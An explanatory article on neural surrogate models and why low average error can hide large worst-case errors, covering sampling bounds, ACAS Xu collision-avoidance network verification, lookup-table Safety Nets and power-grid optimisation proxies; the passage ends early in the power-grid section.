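# Surrogate models with low average error: the small input regions where adversaries and optimisers find them wrong, and how worst-case evaluation looks for them

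## What a surrogate model is, and how a low average error can coexist with a large error somewhere

A surrogate model is an approximation that takes less time, memory or money to evaluate than the thing it approximates, called the target function. The target may be a physics simulator that runs for hours, a table too large for the computer that needs it, or a person's judgement. An engineer evaluates the target at some inputs, fits a model to the results, and then uses the model in place of the target. Today the model is often a neural network.

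Computer programs can have surrogates too. Renda, Ding and Carbin (2021), in *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs*, describe programmers who run a surrogate because it is faster than the original, retrain it for a related task, or search it for good settings to use in the original. One of their examples is llvm-mca, a simulator of about 10,000 lines that predicts how many clock cycles a processor needs for a short piece of code. Their neural surrogate ran 1.6 times as fast as the simulator and differed from it by 9.1% on average. They had required a mean percentage error of at most 10% over a dataset of code snippets, which set no limit on the error for any single snippet.

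Two similar terms mean something else. A "surrogate loss" is a convenient formula that replaces the real objective during training. A "substitute model", sometimes called a surrogate, is an attacker's imitation of someone else's model, built to craft attacks on the original.

### Average error and worst-case error

Write f for the target function, s for the surrogate, and D for the input domain, the set of all inputs on which people mean to use the surrogate. The error at an input x is

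e(x) = |s(x) − f(x)|

with a suitable norm in place of the absolute value if the output is a whole field of numbers. Let P be a probability distribution over D, for instance the one that produced the test data. Then

- mean absolute error = E[e(x)], with x drawn from P
- root mean square error = √E[e(x)²], with x drawn from P
- worst-case error = sup e(x), over all x in D

The worst-case error, also called the uniform or sup-norm error, is never smaller than either average, but the averages place no general upper bound on it. Unlike the two averages, the worst-case error does not depend on P.

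Training minimises an average largely because averages are convenient. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small random batch of examples, computes the mean error on it and adjusts the network's weights to reduce that mean. This works because the mean over a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the mean over all the data. The largest error in a batch is a biased estimate of the largest error in the data, and is usually much smaller.

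The same asymmetry applies to testing. An average error is an integral. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026), a survey of what one can learn about a function from samples, gives the standard bound for estimating an integral from n random points. The typical estimation error shrinks like 1/√n, whatever the number of input dimensions, so a few thousand test points can estimate the average quite well even for a surrogate with hundreds of inputs. The maximum has no comparable bound, because without further assumptions, n evaluations of a function do not limit its value at the next point.

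### A region that holds one input in ten thousand

Suppose that a surrogate's error is 0.1 everywhere except in a region that holds 1 in 10,000 inputs, where it is 10. The mean absolute error is

0.9999 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 10 = 0.101

up from 0.100 without the region. The root mean square error gives large errors more weight, and it rises from 0.10 to √(0.9999 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 100) = 0.14. That is a visible change, but a surrogate with an error of 0.14 everywhere would produce the same number, and the number alone cannot distinguish the two.

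A tester who tries this surrogate on 10,000 random inputs has a (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, chance of missing the region entirely. If one input does land there, the average error in the test is 0.101, so the tester will notice the problem only by looking at the individual errors. Someone who can choose the input can get an error of 10 every time.

The average error limits how many inputs can have a large error. If the mean absolute error is a, then the share of inputs with an error of t or more is at most a/t (Markov's inequality), because a larger share would by itself push the mean above a. For a = 0.101 and t = 10, the limit is about 1% of all inputs, a hundred times the size of the region in the example.

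Tests without failures also put an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose that n independent random tests produce no failure, where a failure is any error above some threshold. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. People who monitor drug safety use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of a side effect in the trial does not mean the drug is free of it.

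With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a region of 1 in 10,000 could still go undetected. Lowering the bound to the region's size takes about 30,000 clean tests. Even then, the bound limits only how often failures occur under the tester's own distribution, not how large they might be.

### Drawn inputs and chosen inputs

Whether the large error matters depends on where the inputs come from. If they are drawn at random from roughly the distribution that the tester used, the surrogate in the example fails badly about once in 10,000 uses, which many users can accept. Two independent uses both fail about once in 100 million.

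In an adversarial environment, the inputs depend on the surrogate's mistakes. An adversary picks inputs in order to make the user lose. An optimiser has no such intent and picks whatever the surrogate scores highest, but if the surrogate scores some region far too high, that region is where the optimiser ends up. (Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse.)

Suppose the inputs in use follow a distribution Q that makes no input more than K times as likely as P does. Then the average error under Q is at most K times the average error under P. If usage has drifted only a little, so that K is 2, the tester's average is still informative. If K is 10,000, Q can lie entirely inside the bad region, where the average error is 10, and the bound of 1,010 is too loose to be useful. An adversary or optimiser that can pick a single point in a continuous domain corresponds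 to no finite K, so only the worst-case error limits the error it can find.

Whoever chooses the inputs doesn't need much insight to find the region, either. A blind search that tries 10,000 random inputs has a 63% chance of hitting it, and one that tries 30,000 has a 95% chance. Surrogates are designed to use little compute, so searches of this length use little too.

Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared random testing with a search for large errors in a simulation study, *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*. Their surrogates were 120 neural operators, networks that map one whole function to another and so can replace a solver for the equations of physics. Part of each network ran on simulated optical hardware with 32 settings, such as the misalignment of a lens, each free to vary within a tolerance. The inputs they varied were combinations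 of these settings. For every network, the search found a combination worse than any of 1,000 random ones, with an error 1.06 to 2.71 times that of the worst random combination (the median was 1.63). For four of the networks, they also tested 100,000 random combinations, and the largest error was still only 0.47 to 0.68 times the error found by the search.

None of the 1,000 random combinations gave an error as large as the one the search found, so the 3/n rule puts the chance of drawing such a combination below 0.3%. (The paper's figure is 0.37%, from a slightly stricter interval.) That bound is correct, even though the search found an error well over twice as large as any in the random test. However, a factor of two or three is far smaller than the factor of 100 in the invented example, and the tolerances were representative values, not measurements of a real device.

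*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports larger errors, but they may not all be errors of the surrogate. The paper examines four neural operators that predict the flow in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs, with test errors of 1.3% to 1.5%. A search that changed a few of the inputs within their physical limits raised the error to between 37% and 63%, depending on the network, whereas random changes of the same size almost never did harm. In the paper's scenario, an intruder falsifies sensor readings while the plant itself stays the same, so even a perfect surrogate would return the wrong flow. The percentages count as surrogate error only to the extent that the simulator, run on the same falsified inputs, would have disagreed with the network.

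*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) measures a surrogate's error at a changed input against the target's output at that same input. Research on adversarial examples developed around image classifiers, where researchers can assume that a tiny change to a picture of a cat leaves the right answer unchanged. A surrogate's right answer changes with the input. If an attacker changes x to x + δ, the surrogate's error is therefore the difference between s(x + δ) and f(x + δ), and comparing s(x + δ) with s(x) or f(x) doesn't measure it. Computing f(x + δ) requires a new run of the computationally intensive target for each input the search tries. In one fluid-flow example where Sun did this, the loss rose from 34.82 to 263.9, about 7.6 times its original value.

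### Corners

Random sampling reaches some parts of an input domain much less often than others. A corner is a part of the domain where several inputs are at or near their limits at once, such as the heaviest load and the strongest wind on the coldest day.

In the d-dimensional unit cube, each input runs from 0 to 1. If an input counts as near its limit when it lies within 0.1 of either end, a uniformly random input is near its limit with probability 0.2. All d inputs are near their limits at once with probability 0.2^d, which is 4% for two inputs, 0.03% for five, and about one in ten million for ten. But 1 − 0.8^10 = 89% of the ten-dimensional cube is near a face, where at least one input is near its limit.

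These two facts can easily mislead a tester. If a tester draws 10,000 random points in ten dimensions and plots the values of each input separately, the points will appear to cover every range right up to its ends. But the chance that at least one of these points lies in any of the cube's 1,024 corners is about one in a thousand. With 32 inputs, as in the optical hardware, corners make up about 4 × 10^−23 of the cube.

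An optimiser has no trouble getting there. If the surrogate's score rises steadily with each input, the maximum over the cube is a corner.

The error is not always worst at a corner, though. In the optical-hardware study, Roy and colleagues tested 24 of the networks with a sampler that tried only random corners, giving it the same budget as their search. For 8 of the 24, the largest error it found came within 10% of the largest error the search found. For four of the heat-exchanger networks, the search found an error 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the sampler did.

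### How little a peak adds to the average

The small volume of corners explains why tests miss them. It doesn't yet explain how a tall error can sit in one without raising the average. For that, suppose that the error cannot change arbitrarily fast: between any two inputs x and y it changes by at most L times their distance. (Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and L the Lipschitz constant. It is a limit on the slope.)

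Let the error reach a height M at some point. At a distance r from that point it must still be at least M − L·r, so it stays above zero out to a radius of M/L. The smallest peak that the slope limit allows is therefore a cone of height M over a ball of radius M/L. To find what the cone adds to the average over the unit cube, slice the ball into thin shells. A shell at radius r has volume d·V_d·r^(d−1)·dr, where V_d is the volume of the ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and summing over the shells from r = 0 to r = M/L gives

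∫ (M − L·r) · d·V_d·r^(d−1) dr = V_d·M^(d+1) / ((d+1)·L^d)

This holds in the interior, where the whole ball fits inside the cube. If the peak stands exactly on a corner, the cube contains only the part of the ball in which every coordinate points inwards. That part is 2^−d of the ball, so the peak adds only 2^−d as much. (The ball's radius must be at most 1.)

For example, with ten inputs and a slope limit of 50, an error peak of height 10 adds about 0.0000002 to the average error if it is in the interior, and about a thousandth of that if it is at a corner.

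The formula also works in reverse. If the average error is a, no interior peak can be higher than

M = ((d+1)·L^d·a / V_d)^(1/(d+1))

and a peak at a corner can be higher by a factor of 2^(d/(d+1)), which is always less than 2. So a slope limit does turn an average into a worst-case guarantee. The table shows how good the guarantee is for an average error of 0.001 and a slope limit of 10.

| Number of inputs | Highest possible peak in the interior | Highest possible peak at a corner |
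|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 9.3 |

With one input, the worst error is at most 141 times the average, but with ten it may be more than 9,000 times the average. Further training also helps less as the number of inputs, d, grows, because halving the highest possible worst error requires cutting the average error by a factor of 2^(d+1), which is 4 for one input and 2,048 for ten.

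*On Least Squares Estimation under Heteroscedastic and Heavy-Tailed Errors* (2019) uses a one-dimensional version of this argument for squared error. In its proofs, the error at a point is at most a constant times the cube root of the product of the slope limit and the squared error.

All of this requires knowing L, the limit on the slope of the error. L depends on both the surrogate and the target, and it is itself a worst-case quantity. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make it arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. For a neural network, one can compute an upper limit on the slope from the weights, though it may be far too high. For the target, people mostly have to assume a limit. Estimating L from random samples has the same problem as estimating the worst error that way, since the samples may miss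 the steep places.

### What smoothness buys before any surrogate exists

The cone argument starts from a surrogate with a known average error. Krieg and Ullrich instead collect results on how many evaluations of the target it takes to build a good surrogate when all we know about the target is that it is smooth. In their field, "worst case" also means that the method must succeed on every target function in some class.

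For functions on the unit cube with a slope of at most 1 (measuring distance by the coordinate that changes most), any method with fixed sample points needs at least (1/(8ε))^d of them to guarantee an error of ε. If ε is 1/80, that is 10^d, or ten billion evaluations for ten inputs. The bound holds for the average error as well as the uniform error. The proof uses a "fooling function", whose value at x is the distance from x to the nearest sample point. This function and its negative are both zero at every sample point, so the method receives the same data for both and returns the same approximation, which must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

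Even with much stronger smoothness, the number of evaluations needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For functions of d inputs with derivatives of every order, all at most 1 in size, a method needs at least 2^(d/2) evaluations (rounding d/2 down) to guarantee any uniform error below 1. That is 32 evaluations for ten inputs and more than 10^15 for a hundred. Choosing sampling points at random often avoids exponential growth for the average error, but not for the uniform error on this class.

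Structure in the target usually reduces the number of samples needed more than smoothness does. If the target is a sum of pieces that each depend on only a few inputs, or if most of the inputs matter very little, then under suitable conditions the number of samples needed for a small average error grows only polynomially with d. Whether a given simulator has such structure depends on the simulator and can't be settled by a general theorem.

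### How many samples uniform accuracy needs

On these smoothness classes, average and uniform accuracy can both be out of reach. A result about neural networks separates the two more clearly. *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) considers targets that are themselves ReLU networks, the common kind whose units compute max(0, x). This setting favours deep learning, since a network can represent the target exactly.

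Their assumptions are as follows. The class of possible targets contains every ReLU network with d inputs, L layers (here L counts layers, and it must be at least 3), up to 3d units per layer, and weights within a limit c. The learner sees the target's exact values, without noise, at m points. It may choose each point in the light of the earlier results, it may use randomness, and it may take as long as it likes to compute. Suppose that it can then reconstruct every target in the class to within ε at every input. The theorem states that

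m ≥ (Ω / (32·d))^d · ε^(−d)

where Ω grows like c^L, and also grows with the width of the layers if c limits each weight separately. So halving the permitted error multiplies the required number of samples by 2^d. For ε = 1/1024 and a separate limit c on each weight, the bound becomes 2^d · c^(d·L) · (3d)^(d·(L−2)). With 15 inputs, 7 layers and c = 2 this is about 10^160, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

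The proof is close to the cone argument. A small ReLU network can produce a function that is zero everywhere except for a single narrow bump. The theorem needs three layers because networks with two cannot do this. If we divide the cube into somewhat more than m cells, some cell contains none of the learner's m points, however the learner places them, so the learner cannot tell whether the target has a bump there. A cell is about m^(−1/d) wide, and the height of a bump of fixed slope is proportional to its width. With 15 inputs, a thousand times as many samples therefore reduce the height by a factor of only about 1.6.

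The same bump adds very little to the average error, because it occupies only about 1/m of the volume. Berner and colleagues note that, by standard results, the number of samples needed for a small mean square error on these network classes grows only polynomially with d, though the computation may still be infeasible. Uniform accuracy on the same targets takes exponentially many samples, and a matching upper bound confirms the ε^(−d) scaling.

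An earlier paper, *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021), showed that the number of samples needed for a uniform guarantee grows at least like ε^(−d), but only in the limit of very small ε and without explicit constants. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) extended the analysis to neural operators. The limit on uniform error is stricter there, because N samples cannot give a guarantee of the form N^(−β) for any β above zero.

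Lower bounds like these concern unfavourable targets, but ordinary training can run into the same problem. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of a single input. The network's mean absolute error was 0.0028 and its worst-case error was 0.19, about 68 times as large. They also did 8,640 training runs on randomly generated target networks with one or three inputs, and found a clear gap between the average and worst-case errors. In the example they examined closely, the large errors came from spikes in the target that fell between the sampled points, as in the proof.

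The theorem shows that every learning method does badly on at least one network in the class. It doesn't show whether any particular target is hard, and the paper leaves to future work whether most targets are hard or only a few contrived ones. The bound is specific to ReLU networks and depends heavily on how large the weights may be. If each layer's weights have a Euclidean norm of at most 1 and there are 15 inputs, the bound exceeds a single sample only when ε is below about 1/11,500.

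The theorem's most important limitation, for someone approximating a real simulator, is its assumption that nothing is known about the target except the size of the network and the size of its weights. An engineer usually knows more. For instance, if a low-degree polynomial is known to approximate the target well, an engineer can get uniform accuracy by fitting the polynomial to a manageable number of samples. The theorem also does not rule out formal verification, which can sometimes prove a bound on the error for every input if the finished surrogate and a full description of the target, not just samples of it, are available.

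## Aircraft collision avoidance: neural networks that replace a large lookup table

Engineers know the target of one aviation surrogate completely, because it is a finite table. The table is the core of ACAS Xu (ACAS stands for Airborne Collision Avoidance System), which serves unmanned aircraft. Other members of the ACAS X family serve aircraft with pilots on board. Once a second, ACAS Xu tracks its own aircraft, the ownship, and a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn by 3. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, called "collisions" below, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

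Seven numbers describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Dividing each range into steps gives a grid of 120 million states. For each state, a computer works out a score for every advisory by dynamic programming. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule:

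Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s, and R is a reward that penalises collisions, alerts and changes of advisory. T is the probability that state s′ comes next. The sum is over all next states s′, the maximum is over the next advisory a′, and γ is a discount factor. The computer applies the rule repeatedly until the scores converge. In flight, the system looks up the nearest grid state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

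The full table takes hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers thinned it out by a factor of 180, it holds 600 million scores and takes over 2 GB. To run on older avionics computers, it would have to be smaller than about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

### Compressing the table a thousandfold

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced the table with a neural network of about 600,000 parameters, which takes 2.4 MB. Ordinary squared error turned out to be a poor training loss. In many states the two best advisories have nearly the same score, so a small error can swap them and send the aircraft the other way. They therefore made the loss asymmetric. If e is the network's score for an advisory minus the table's score, the loss is

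- e², if the error favours the right choice (the best advisory scored too high, or another scored too low)
- c·e², if an advisory other than the best scored too high
- 4c·e², if the best advisory scored too low

The constant c is greater than 1, and the factor of 4 offsets the four other advisories for every best one. (Julian and Kochenderfer later used c = 40 and added a term proportional to |e| to the two penalised cases.) The network kept 90–94% of the table's turning advisories with the asymmetric loss, compared with 72–74% with plain squared error.

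The asymmetric loss is still an average over grid states, and the network did well on average. Its root mean square error was 0.92, compared with a standard deviation of about 18 in the scores. Its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of grid states, or about 2.4 million, though many of these differences may be harmless.

A single network of this size took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and time to loss of vertical separation (nine values). Only one network ran at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

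The single large network was tested in 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors and varied geometries. After the table was revised, the 45 small networks were tested in 10 million.

| Networks tested | Encounters | Collisions per 10,000 with the table | Collisions per 10,000 with the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large network | 1.5 million | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| 45 small networks, first version | 10 million | 1.47 | 1.85 |
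| 45 small networks, final version | 10 million | 1.47 | 1.45 |

The first set of small networks was clearly worse than the table. One cause was a penalty on "clear of conflict" that applies only in a band of states where the aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if both flew straight. The score drops abruptly at the edge of the band, and the networks, being continuous functions, made large errors there. Julian and colleagues took the penalty out of the training data and added it back to the networks' output with a short formula. They also changed the training to account for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. After both changes, the networks performed about as well as the table.

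### From single decisions to whole encounters

Simulations like these estimate how often collisions happen, but they can't show that none is possible. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver of the same name that can prove statements about a network for every input in a range, and first applied it to the 45 prototype networks. To prove, for instance, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, the solver searches for an input that breaks the rule. Each of a network's 300 ReLU units outputs either its input or zero. If we fix which of the two each unit outputs, the network reduces to linear equations, but there are up to 2^300 combinations to try.

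Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It lets units violate the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. A search that ends without finding a counterexample proves the property. Verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so some searches will take a very long time, but Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

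Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks. Each property concerns a single decision, but a collision results from dozens of decisions and how the aircraft move between them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that there was no proof that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position.

Julian and Kochenderfer tried to supply such a proof for HorizontalCAS, a simplified open-source relative of ACAS Xu. They divided the state space into 74 million cells and used a solver to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell. Starting from the edge of the sensing range, they then computed which cells the aircraft could reach second by second. No collision cell was reachable, which proved the system safe if the ownship flew at exactly 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, with fixed turn rates. The calculation took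 227 CPU-hours. The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so its safety proofs hold, but a collision it finds may be an artefact of the cells. The proof failed for that reason when the two aircraft flew at equal speeds.

### Working backwards from every collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from the collisions instead. They assumed conditions that favour the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship also keeps its speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors are perfect. Sensor noise or a slow response therefore can't explain any failure they find. The method has six steps.

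1. **Round the states.** The networks receive the rounded values of a grid cell, not the exact positions, heading and speeds. In the first run, the cells were 500 feet wide in position, 100 ft/s in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading.
2. **List every collision.** Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can sit at the origin, flying east. Four position cells, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of flight (level or changing altitude) make 1,267,200 sets of collision states.
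3. **Go back one second.** For a given advisory, the motion over one second is a linear map. Inverting it gives the exact set of states from which the aircraft could have come.
4. **Run the networks on those states.** Cells where the networks would have issued a different advisory drop out. Because the advisory before that one is unknown, the method tries all five possibilities.
5. **Repeat.** The search for a set ends when no states are left, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. If every search runs out of states, the rounded system is safe.
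6. **Replay each hit.** If a search gets outside the range, Bak and Tran pick a starting point there and fly the encounter forwards with the original networks, without rounding. A collision in this replay is a real counterexample. If there is none, they make the grid finer and start again.

A forward search that starts with the aircraft 60,000 feet apart has to find a path to a collision, which is a small target at that distance. The backward search starts from the collision and only has to check whether any sequence of earlier states leads to it. It also uses only the networks' outputs, so their size and internal structure don't matter.

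The first counterexample usually appeared within a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, and it was still a counterexample when replayed. In one encounter, an intruder flying at 1,100 ft/s approached an ownship from behind, which was flying at 114 ft/s. The ownship was already clear of the intruder's path, and the two would have missed each other without any collision avoidance system. But the networks turned the ownship back, and after about a minute the aircraft were 254 feet apart.

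Bak and Tran then looked for speeds at which they could prove safety. They proved the rounded system safe with the ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, in a proof that covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 ft/s, they found a counterexample in which the aircraft came within 498.5 feet of each other, slightly under the 500-foot limit.

The proof covers only the rounded system. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) object in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that rounding amounts to analysing a surrogate of the system. This is true of the proof, but it doesn't affect the counterexamples, which Bak and Tran confirmed on the original networks.

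### How random runs compare

To see what random testing would have found, Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for level flight and another 100 for changing altitude, under the same favourable assumptions. They drew the starting positions and speeds uniformly from the whole operating range.

In level flight, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about 1 in 88,000 encounters. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07, or about 1 in 21 million, so more than 90% of batches would contain none. Random testing could therefore show that the networks are unsafe in level flight, but it was much worse at showing how far the danger extends.

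| Collisions found | 150 million random runs | Backward method |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest ownship, level flight | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Slowest intruder, level flight | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, changing altitude | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

The backward method shows that the networks can fail even when the ownship flies faster than 500 ft/s. The random level-flight collisions alone could reasonably suggest that failures occur only when a very fast intruder meets a very slow ownship, because the intruder's mean speed in those collisions was 998 ft/s and the ownship's was 133 ft/s.

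It is less clear how much these cases matter in practice. The networks accept speeds up to 1,200 ft/s, but the later ACAS Xu standard covers speeds only up to 600 knots, about 1,013 ft/s. Of the four counterexamples that Bak and Tran describe in detail, three have an intruder faster than that. The exception is the encounter with the 390 ft/s intruder, in which the ownship flew at 111 ft/s. The standard's limit also reduces the practical relevance of their safety proof, because the speeds the proof covers are almost entirely above it.

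### The network, the table or the geometry?

A collision in these tests could have three causes: the networks departed from the table, the table itself gives bad advice, or the collision was unavoidable from the start. The obvious experiment is to replay the counterexamples with the table in place of the networks. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, and no published study appears to have run this experiment for ACAS Xu, but there is some indirect evidence on each cause.

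Little of the networks' failure comes from encounters in which a collision was unavoidable. Bak and Tran's intruder flies straight and starts more than 11 miles away, so it can't chase the ownship down whatever the system advises, as a faster intruder that was free to manoeuvre could. In the least promising of their four encounters, the aircraft collided even though the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might have helped, but a strong turn in either direction, started at that moment and held, would have kept the ownship more than 2,500 feet from the intruder's path. Their published trace shows that the ownship was then about 6,200 feet from that path and flying at 140 ft/s, a speed at which a strong turn follows a circle with a radius of about 2,700 feet. The networks instead commanded a weak right turn and mostly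 kept to it, which brought the ownship onto the path just as the intruder arrived.

Teuber and colleagues analysed a related set of networks that give vertical advisories. They started from an existing mathematical proof of which advisories are safe in which states, and counted a collision as a failure only if it was avoidable from the start. With an intruder in level flight, the networks were safe after two of the eight previous advisories examined and unsafe after the other six, for each of which the analysis listed between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of failure. In one example, an aircraft is climbing as advised when the network advises a steep descent, and it collides with the intruder six seconds later.

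The table is a more plausible cause. Its scores are themselves averages, computed from assumed probabilities of how aircraft move, and its rewards trade safety against needless alerts. A table can therefore be optimal under those assumptions and rewards and still allow some rare collisions. Teuber and colleagues report that earlier work had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe, before anyone compressed it. When Julian and Kochenderfer lowered the table's penalty for alerts and retrained HorizontalCAS on the new table, they could prove it safe for a wider range of turn rates.

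At least one of the counterexamples looks like a compression error. In the encounter with the slow intruder, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, so a sensible table would give the same advice for both, but the network receives them as opposite ends of an input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause.

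The only direct comparison of the table and the networks is a set of simulations by Julian and colleagues, in which the final networks had about as many collisions as the table. So compression doesn't seem to add much danger overall in ordinary traffic. But the table and the networks can fail in different encounters. Julian and colleagues show one in which the table leads to a collision and the networks avoid it by alerting seven seconds earlier. Since the totals are nearly equal, there are presumably about as many encounters in which only the networks lead to a collision.

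How the failures divide between the table and the compression is still unknown.

### Storing the corrections

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, measure compression error directly. They merge an ACAS Xu network and a smaller version of it into one network that outputs the difference between the two, and compute the largest difference. When the original is a lookup table, a Safety Net can check the network against every entry and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system uses the stored answer if there is one for the current state, and otherwise runs the network.

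Part of the motivation is regulatory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects of machine learning in aircraft. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks for measurable limits on how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on its training data, verification against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour across the whole operating range, including corner cases. Statistical testing alone can't provide this, because no finite set of tests covers a large input space. EASA also concedes in the guidance that the limits from statistical learning theory are usually too loose to help with large networks. In June 2026 it proposed a new version, still under consultation, that keeps the central demands.

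The first Safety Nets, from 2021, used formal verification. Their designers took aircraft at the same altitude and two fixed speeds, divided the states into 304,000 boxes, and used solvers to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. The system stored the table's answer for every box where the solvers could not confirm agreement. The networks agreed with the table in about 95–96% of cases.

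In 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published a simpler version for HorizontalCAS and for VerticalCAS, its counterpart for climbing and descending. They trained networks to pick the best advisory, ran them on every point of the grid, and stored each point where a network's advisory differed from the table's. They used no separate test set because the grid contains every input the system will ever use.

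| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks right, before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Right after correction | 100% | 100% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Even a poor network would give a correct system, but it would need a longer list of corrections, and therefore more memory, than a better one.

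By Julian and Kochenderfer's figures, the tables that Christensen and colleagues compressed take about 41 MB for the horizontal system and 1.22 GB for the vertical one, so the reductions are roughly eightfold and fivefold. Christensen and colleagues instead compare the totals with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs, which makes the horizontal system look almost a thousand times smaller and the vertical one about 18 times smaller.

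Even this comparison favours the new networks, because those tables hold a score for every advisory and the networks give only the best one. A plain list of the best advisory at each grid point, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, each less than the corresponding Safety Net. Storing the corrections more compactly would shrink the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB. Dropping the scores also removes information that ACAS Xu uses to weigh several intruders against each other and to allow for uncertain positions. Christensen and colleagues present the sizes as a demonstration on a reduced problem. The full ACAS Xu range would need on the order of a billion grid points for each network, compared with 53,792 in HorizontalCAS.

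The 100% figure applies only to the grid points. If the networks received the exact state of an encounter, the check would not cover their answers between those points, where a network's output can change as much as its slope allows. Christensen and colleagues avoid this by rounding every state to the nearest grid point in flight, so the system gives only answers that they have checked. It remains an open question whether the answer for the grid point suits the real encounter. Directions on the HorizontalCAS grid are 9 degrees apart, which is more than a mile at a distance of 40,000 feet. The 2021 version, which used boxes, covered the space between grid points, but only for two fixed speeds.

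A Safety Net also reproduces the table's mistakes, because advice counts as correct here if it matches the table. Checking whether the aircraft would stay apart would still require following whole encounters, as Bak and Tran did. Rounding would then be part of the system that flies, so a proof about the rounded system would apply to the real one.

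## Power grids: networks that predict how to run generators, and errors at the edge of the input range

A Safety Net can compare a network with its target at every input because the inputs lie on a finite grid. Demand for electricity varies continuously, so a surrogate that helps to run a power grid can't be checked at every input. Researchers have still been able to prove worst-case bounds for these surrogates because the target is an optimisation problem with known equations.

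Engineers call the problem optimal power flow (OPF). A power grid consists of buses, the points where generators and consumers connect, and the lines between them. Given the demand at each bus, the operator wants the cheapest way to run the generators. If g_i is the output of generator i and c_i its cost per megawatt, the simplest version is to minimise Σ c_i·g_i such that

- total generation equals total demand
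- every generator stays between its minimum and maximum output
- the flow on every line stays within the line's limit

In this "DC" version, voltage magnitude is constant and line flows are linear functions of generation and demand, so a computer can solve the problem exactly as a linear program. The full "AC" version adds varying voltages and reactive power (power that oscillates between equipment without doing useful work). Its equations are nonlinear, and the cheapest solution is hard to find.

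Operators need a fast surrogate because they solve the problem often. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, give the example of simulating one day in hourly steps under 10,000 scenarios, which requires 240,000 solutions. For a DC-type model with 9,241 buses, they give times of about 12 minutes for a conventional solver on 24 processors and 0.64 seconds for their neural networks.

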